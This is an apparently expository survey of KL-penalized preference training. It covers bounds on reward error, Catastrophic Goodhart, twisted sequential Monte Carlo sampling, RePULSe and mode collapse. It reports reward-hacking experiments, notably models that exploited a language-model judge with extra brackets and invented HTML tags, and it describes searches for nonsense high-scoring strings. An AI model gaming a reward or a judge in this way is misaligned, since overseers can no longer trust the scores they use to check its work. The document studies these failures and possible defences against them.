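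Suppose an action has reference probability 0.001, and the training reward is 1 too high for that action and correct for all others. At β = 1, the average of exp(βΔr) is 0.999 + 0.001 × 2.718, or 1.0017, and the correction is 0.0017. At β = 10, the exponential is 22,026, the average is 23.03, and the correction is 0.314. If every action's true reward is zero, the optimal policy takes the overrated action 0.27% of the time at β = 1 and 95.7% of the time at β = 10. The bound is exact in this case because the regularized objective minus the correction is zero, which equals the true reward.

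The policy switches to action a when π0(a) exp(βΔr(a)) is close to one, that is, when the error Δr(a) reaches about (1/β) log(1/π0(a)). This quantity also limits how far the adversary can lower a single reward. For an action with π0(a) = 0.001, it is 6.91 at β = 1 and 0.69 at β = 10.

In a longer task, the correction applies separately in each state, using the reference policy's action probabilities in that state. It does not depend on how often the reference policy reaches the state. If the reward is 1 too high for every action in a rarely reached state, the correction there is 1 at any β.

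### Heavy-tailed errors

For a language model, one can treat a whole response as a single action, and the number of possible responses is practically unlimited. The correction is then useful only if the average of exp(βΔr) is finite. If the error follows a normal distribution with variance σ² under the reference policy, the correction is βσ²/2. If the error is heavy-tailed, its probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−tx), so exp(βx) times that probability grows without limit. The average of exp(βΔr) is at least as large as this product for every x, so it is infinite at every β and the bound provides no guarantee.

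Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that things can go wrong when the bound is empty, though an empty bound alone does not prove that they will. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target reward and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some policy exceeds the target on average and stays within the limit. Their proof shifts a little probability onto extreme scores. Suppose the reference policy produces a score above x with probability 1/x³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds more than 1 to the average, at a KL divergence of 0.013. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in a million also adds more than 1, at a divergence of only 0.00003. When the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality has a light tail, the extra score does not improve true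 quality. They noted that training might not find such a policy, since it is only one of many that score highly.

Their results for light-tailed errors are more favourable. If the error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, average true quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, when both are normal with variance 1, the optimal policy's true quality is β above the reference policy's average, and the corrected bound guarantees half of that.

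Independence is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues gave a counterexample in which true quality is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 for responses with quality between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet as the score threshold rises, the average quality of the responses above it tends to zero, the same as before selection, because nearly all the highest scores come from large errors on responses in that middle range.

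To see which case applies, they examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were roughly normal on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, but harder to classify on 30,000 random token sequences. They also searched for nonsense strings that score highly. The best one they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under Llama was −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.02, a very small gain for a KL divergence of 13.35.

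Light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed, and light tails alone do not make a reward safe to optimize. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true performance declines when training pushes too hard against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that errors depend on quality. They think the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of training on human feedback.

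### Experiments on reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high training reward by doing something the designers did not want. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, defined it relative to a reference policy. The training reward must correlate with the true reward on the states and actions that the reference policy visits, and hacking means that the optimized policy earns less true reward than the reference policy does. For a correlation of ρ, they proved that

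true gain ≥ (1/ρ) [training gain − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

with each gain measured over the reference policy and divided by that reward's standard deviation. The χ² divergence is the average of μ/μ0 − 1 under the new policy, where μ and μ0 are the two policies' visitation frequencies. With a correlation of 0.9 and a χ² of 1, any gain in training reward above 0.44 standard deviations guarantees some true gain.

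This bound needs only a correlation and finite variances, so it can still be informative when errors are heavy-tailed. However, the χ² penalty for making rare actions more likely is much harsher than the KL penalty. In the example above, raising an action's probability from 0.001 to 0.957 gives a KL divergence of 6.4 and a χ² divergence of 914. The χ² divergence is twice the α-divergence at α = 2, so it belongs to the family that the 2022 paper analysed.

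Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting and each penalty at its best strength. In the language-model test, a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the training reward. The reference policy earned a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it slightly to 16.81 and training with a χ² penalty raised it to 16.94.

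The KL penalty on actions did less well in a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes, where the training reward put too much weight on the cost of insulin. In thousands of reward units, the reference policy scored −72.6 and unpenalized training scored −599. The KL penalty scored −73.4, no better than the reference policy, while a χ² penalty on visitation frequencies scored −47.6. A policy can stay close to the reference policy's actions by giving slightly less insulin at each step, and still bring the patient to dangerous glucose levels that the reference policy seldom reaches. At those levels the training reward is wrong about every action, so the correction within that state is large. A penalty on visitation frequencies takes into account how rarely the reference policy reaches that state.

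More recently, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hacked solutions tend to be sharp peaks of the training reward, where small changes to the policy lose much of the gain. Instead of the KL penalty, they used a penalty on the squared size of the training gradient, which steers the model towards flatter regions. They trained Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The table shows win rates against reference answers for AlpacaFarm and the percentage of correct answers for GSM8K.

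| Task and source of reward | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6 | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, reward model | 3B | 26.3 | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| GSM8K, fixed rules | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| GSM8K, language-model judge | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
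| GSM8K, language-model judge | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The value of the KL penalty depended on how easily the policy could exploit the reward. When fixed rules checked the answers, the penalty made no real difference to the larger model and hurt the smaller one's performance. When a language model judged the answers, the larger model trained without a penalty learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and its accuracy fell to 1.9%, compared with 55.5% with the KL penalty. The gradient penalty did better in every row of the results, but the models were small, and the theory behind it assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete. Ackermann and colleagues also warned that the gradient penalty could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong.

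Another experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows a limit of any analysis based only on the optimal policy. They periodically reset the reference policy to the current model during training. In theory, i rounds of resetting have the same optimum as a single KL penalty with 1/i of the weight. In practice, resetting raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on a summarization task from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed weight they tried matched it. They attributed the gain to the path of training, because the model settles into flatter regions before each reset. The adversarial guarantee can't explain the difference because it depends only on the final policy, the reference policy and β.

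### The case for the KL penalty

The KL penalty is easy to compute because it requires only the probabilities that the two models assign to each sampled response, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had to train an additional network to estimate visitation frequencies. Their objection about rare states does not apply to a chatbot that gives a single response, because the whole response counts as one decision. They expect the difference to matter for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

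The penalty is also effective when the reference policy rarely takes the overrated actions. Kwa and colleagues' nonsense string scored 1.9 above the average, but its log probability was −1,340, so an optimal policy would be unlikely to produce it unless β exceeded about 700, which means a penalty weight below about 0.0014. When many responses share a flaw, the protection depends on their combined reference probability. The brackets and tags that led Ackermann and colleagues' judge to overrate responses appeared in ordinary sampling during training, so they were presumably far more common than that string. A penalty weak enough to permit much learning offers less protection against them.

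## Language model alignment as sampling from a target distribution

The optimal policy under a KL penalty is a reweighted version of the base model, so preference training is an attempt to sample from a target distribution. In the essay *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, Brekelmans describes several other ways of steering a model in the same terms. Each one reweights the base model by a nonnegative score φ on the finished output:

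π*(text) = π0(text) φ(text) / Z

In preference training, φ is exp(βr). For a hard constraint, such as requiring a correct answer or valid syntax, φ is 1 for outputs that satisfy it and 0 for the rest. In guided generation, φ can be a classifier's probability that the output belongs to a chosen class, such as text that a content filter would flag.

If we read φ as the probability of some observation given the output, this formula is Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, and the target is the distribution of outputs given the observation. The essay builds on a 2018 tutorial by Sergey Levine, which treated reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. In 2022 Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley applied the idea to language models, arguing that the KL penalty turns reward maximization into Bayesian updating. They also separated the choice of target from the choice of method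 for approximating it. For example, fine-tuning a model and filtering its outputs can both approximate the same target.

### Why sampling needs a forecast

A language model writes one token at a time, but the score is available only for the finished text. Take a model that writes two tokens, each equally likely to be A or B:

| Text | Base probability | Score | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
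| AA | 0.25 | 1 | 0.714 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.143 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.143 |

The average score under the base model is Z = 0.35, and dividing each product of base probability and score by Z gives the last column. To choose the first token correctly, a sampler needs the base model's average final score after each choice, which is 0.5 after A and 0.2 after B. These averages are the optimal values of the twist function ψ, which forecasts the final score from a partial text. The target probability of starting with A is then 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.35, or 0.714. At every step, the correct probability of the next token is its base probability times the twist after it, divided by the twist before it. After A, the second token must be A, since 0.5 × 1 / 0.5 is 1.

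When φ is exp(βr), dividing the logarithm of the optimal twist by β gives the soft value from that point on, which differs from the ordinary expected reward. At β = 1, the reward for AB is log 0, or minus infinity, so the base model's expected reward after A is also minus infinity. But the soft value after A is log 0.5, or −0.69, because the sampler can still avoid AB.

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for real text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^70 ways to continue a text by 15 tokens, so the twists have to come from a learned approximation.

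The essay applies the same account to diffusion models, which generate images or molecules by removing noise in small steps. The gradient of the soft value gives the direction to push each step. A common shortcut is to estimate this value by scoring the model's current guess at the finished output, which requires no training but can be crude.

### Weighting and resampling partial texts

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, the prize-winning paper, used learned twists to sample from such targets. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a set of K partial texts. At each step it extends every text by one token, gives each a weight, and draws a new set of K in proportion to the weights. Promising texts may be copied several times and poor ones dropped. If q is the distribution that proposes the next token, the weight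 is

[π0(token) / q(token)] × [twist after the token / twist before it]

At the last step, the true score φ replaces the twist.

In the two-token example, suppose the base model proposes the tokens for four texts, and two start with A and two with B. Each text starting with A has weight 0.5, and each starting with B has weight 0.2. After resampling, an average of 2.86 of the four texts start with A, which is the required 71.4%. At the second step, AA has weight 1/0.5 = 2, AB has weight 0, and BA and BB have weight 1. Multiplying the average weights from the two steps gives an estimate of Z.

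This estimate is correct on average even if the twists are wrong, because each twist multiplies the weight at one step and divides it at the next. But bad twists make the estimate noisier, since the sampler discards partial texts that would have ended well.

The sampler can also use the twists to propose tokens by drawing each token in proportion to its base probability times its twist. With exact twists, every text in the example then has a weight of 0.35 at the first step and 1 at the second, and is an exact sample from the target. Always picking the token with the highest twist would produce only AA and so would not sample from the target distribution.

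### Learning the twists

Zhao and colleagues introduced contrastive twist learning, which fits the twists by minimizing, at each position in the text, the KL divergence from the target's distribution over partial texts to the distribution the twists imply. This direction heavily penalizes twists that give too little probability to partial texts that are likely under the target, so it discourages pruning them early.

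Each update raises the log twist on partial texts taken from target samples and lowers it on partial texts drawn from the distribution implied by the current twists. If the twists for A and B start out equal, the implied distribution starts with A 50% of the time, compared with 71.4% for the target. The gradient is therefore 0.214 for log ψ(A) and −0.214 for log ψ(B), and it reaches zero when ψ(A) is 2.5 times ψ(B). Only the ratio matters, because multiplying every twist at one position by the same constant leaves resampling unchanged.

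Learning requires samples from the target distribution, which are difficult to get. Rejection sampling, which generates texts from the base model and keeps each with a probability proportional to its score, sometimes works. For cases where it doesn't, Zhao and colleagues generated a batch of complete texts with the current sampler and weighted them by their true scores.

### Bounding log Z

Measuring how close a sampler is to its target requires log Z. Zhao and colleagues bounded log Z by adapting the lower and upper bounds that Brekelmans and colleagues had used for mutual information. The lower bound is again the average log of the estimate of Z. For the upper bound, they placed one exact target sample among the K texts and kept it through every resampling step.

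The bounds are easy to check with one text at a time. Suppose the sampler picks A or B as the first token with equal probability and chooses the second token correctly. A text's total weight is then 0.5 if it starts with A and 0.2 if it starts with B. The average log weight is −1.151 under the sampler, which is the lower bound, and −0.955 under the target, which is the upper bound. The true log Z is −1.050. The gap between the bounds, 0.196, is the sum of the KL divergences between the sampler and the target in both directions. With more texts, the gap is an upper limit on the same sum, with the sampler replaced by the distribution of a text drawn from the final weighted set.

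### Results on small models

The first test used TinyStories, a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and a target restricted to stories that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Finding such a story by rejection sampling could take hundreds of thousands of attempts. Drawing complete stories from the base model and weighting them generally found none. Resampling with learned twists gave tight bounds given enough samples, and using the twists to propose tokens gave tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer. Resampling made no difference once the twists were used this way, because the proposals already contained the twists' information.

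Zhao and colleagues then compared single samples from several methods on three tasks. The tasks were toxic stories with a smoother score, one-star product reviews from GPT-2 Medium, and infilling, in which the model writes 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token ending. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and distributional policy gradient (DPG) trains a model to imitate target samples. Each cell gives KL(q, π*) and then KL(π*, q), where q is the sampler and lower values are better.

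| Method | Toxic stories | Reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11, 1.07 | 0.55, 0.47 | 23.93, 8.87 |
| Twists from soft Q-learning | 1.52, 1.42 | 0.94, 0.81 | 31.35, 14.96 |
| Twists from classifying target against base samples (SIXO) | 1.71, 1.98 | 0.73, 0.59 | 20.34, 7.43 |
| DPG | 1.09, 1.12 | 0.72, 0.57 | 13.27, 4.90 |
| PPO | 0.98, 1.32 | 1.04, 0.87 | 19.37, 14.07 |

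Contrastive twists did best on reviews, but DPG clearly beat them on infilling in both directions of the divergence. Exact target samples are easy to get for infilling, because the base model can write 25 tokens and the last 10 can serve as the given ending. DPG learns directly from such samples, whereas contrastive learning also needs samples from the distribution that its own twists imply, which it can only approximate. The team recommended DPG when exact samples are available and contrastive twists when they are not. Measuring both directions is useful because a method can do well in only one. On toxic stories, PPO had the lowest divergence in the direction it optimizes but a higher one in the other, which is more sensitive to target outputs that the sampler misses.

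### Later work on twists

Contrastive learning works poorly when the base model almost never produces what the target requires. *Improving Constrained Generation in Language Models via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) tested this on the same story model by raising the toxicity score to the power β. Rejection sampling accepted 0.99% of stories at β = 1 and 0.06% at β = 10, which left few good examples for learning the twists. Kim, Nam and Lee then fine-tuned the base model on the sampler's own output and relearned the twists, adjusting the score so that the target stayed the same. The divergence KL(π*, q) fell from 7.971 to 7.030 after one round, but only to 7.016 after two.

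Kim and colleagues also noted that the sampler evaluates the twist at every token, which makes large twist networks impractical. *Contrastive Distribution Matching for Amortized Sequential Monte Carlo in Discrete Diffusion* (2026) makes the twist faster to evaluate by computing it from the base model's last hidden state. The added network takes less than 5% of the base model's running time.

Other groups have applied the approach to harder tasks. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, used it to reduce the number of samples and the costly step-by-step labels previously needed to check solutions. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, used sequential Monte Carlo to constrain the form and meaning of text. *On the Power of (Approximate)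 Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats reasoning at inference time as sampling from a reward-weighted target, with an approximate reward model in place of the optimal twist.

A twist can predict final scores well overall and still be useless for resampling. *LatticeSMC* (2026), which concerns sequences generated in chunks to accompany music, explains that some prompts lead to higher scores than others, so a network can predict scores accurately by recognizing the prompt. But resampling compares partial outputs for the same prompt, and the network may rank those no better than chance. Accuracy therefore has to be measured within each set of partial outputs being compared.

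### RePULSe

The same tools can search for a model's worst outputs. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it. As training succeeds, this happens less and less often, and progress on rare failures slows. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, proposed a method called RePULSe that trains a second model to find these outputs. The second model's target is

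π(text) exp(−β × reward) / Z

where π is the main model as it currently stands. The minus sign makes low-reward outputs more likely instead of less.

Each training step makes two updates to the main model. The first is an ordinary reinforcement learning update on outputs the main model generates. The second lowers the probability of low-reward outputs that a second model generates, with importance weights correcting for that model's remaining mismatch with its target distribution. The second model learns by a less compute-intensive version of contrastive twist learning, chosen because it should cover as many kinds of failure as possible. Its target changes as the main model improves.

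In a toy test with two-token outputs, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the exact probability of a bad output, defined as one containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. With standard methods, this probability fell quickly and then levelled off. RePULSe kept lowering it, with almost the same average reward.

The main experiments used a 135-million-parameter model writing up to 20 tokens and a 1-billion-parameter model writing up to 100. Both trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial. For each trained model, the team plotted the average reward net of the KL penalty against the share of outputs whose reward fell below a threshold, −5 for the smaller model and −7 for the larger. RePULSe gave a better trade-off than the standard methods with the larger model, and also with the smaller model in the range where bad outputs were already rare. It also appeared to make the models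 more resistant to adversarial prompts. Half of RePULSe's samples came from the second model, so the main model received half as many updates as in the standard methods.

That disadvantage mattered little here because the main models were close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, training takes longer to converge, and RePULSe performed much worse than standard methods that made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expected it to catch up with enough computation, but lacked the resources to check. They also warned that the second model may be less able to find failures in larger or better-trained models, where there are fewer to learn from.

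RePULSe relies on the reward model to identify bad outputs, so it can't find harmful outputs that the reward model overrates. It therefore addresses a different problem from the reward hacking in the previous section.

### The mode-collapse objection

All of this assumes that the target is worth sampling from. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, argued that it often is not, because nearly all of its probability can sit on one kind of answer. Their argument compares two outputs, y1 and y2. Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, leaving

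log [π*(y1) / π*(y2)] = log [π0(y1) / π0(y2)] + β[r(y1) − r(y2)]

If two outputs are equally likely under the base model, a reward difference of 0.1 at a penalty weight of 0.001 makes the higher-reward one e^100 (more than 10^43) times as probable. If their rewards are equal, as when a checker gives every correct answer a 1, their probability ratio stays the same as in the base model, whatever the penalty weight. A correct solution that the base model writes 15 times less often than another remains 15 times rarer, so even perfect training would produce a model with little variety.

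*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse only in the sense that probabilities stay above zero. A probability of 10^−43 satisfies that condition but contributes nothing to diversity, so the proof does not contradict *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

Two further papers attribute mode collapse to other causes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The paper instead divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) analyses training with neither a KL penalty nor an entropy bonus. Every mixture of correct answers earns the same reward, but in an idealized model of one training method, the one that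 starts out most common takes over.

The inference view helps separate these cases. If the target is broad but the trained model is narrow, the problem lies in the training method, and the two KL divergences can be used to detect it. If the target itself is narrow, a better sampler will still produce narrow outputs, so the target has to change. The KL-regularized objective allows this because a suitable reward can make almost any distribution optimal. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is a log ratio of desired to reference probabilities, and the optimal policy recovers both peaks of a two-peaked target.

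GX-Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy of this kind. They pick a good output z that the base model finds likely, and replace the reward of every output y above a quality threshold with

r(z) + (1/β)[log π0(z) − log π0(y)]

Multiplying π0(y) by the exponential of β times this reward cancels π0(y), so all the good outputs become equally probable. In experiments on language models and models that design molecules, this increased diversity without lowering quality.

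The cancellation also removes some of the KL penalty's protection. If Kwa and colleagues' nonsense string scored above the threshold, the new target would make it as likely as a sensible answer. In practice, the method changes rewards only for outputs the model samples during training, so a string this rare would probably never come up. But a more common flaw that the reward model overrates could spread.

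Conditioning the base model on a correct answer is meant to preserve the relative frequencies of correct answers, including the original 15-to-1 ratio. That is reasonable if those frequencies reflect how natural or plausible the answers are, but it is a poor choice for finding unusual proofs or new molecules.

### Published views on benefits and misuse

Both papers by Zhao, Brekelmans and their coauthors include a statement on social effects. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues listed three benefits for safety: steering models towards human preferences, automating the search for harmful outputs, and estimating or bounding the probability of rare behaviour. They also warned that malicious users with access to a model's weights could misuse the work, since changing one sign turns a method for producing harmless text into one for producing harmful text.

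The concern is more concrete for RePULSe, because its second model is in some sense trained to be harmful. In 2025 Zhao and colleagues wrote that their models were too weak to do much damage, but that a capable version could cause significant harm if someone released, stole or leaked it. They added that anyone can get a similar result by running ordinary reinforcement learning on the negated reward, so the method generally creates no new capability. Both papers conclude that the benefits probably outweigh the risks.
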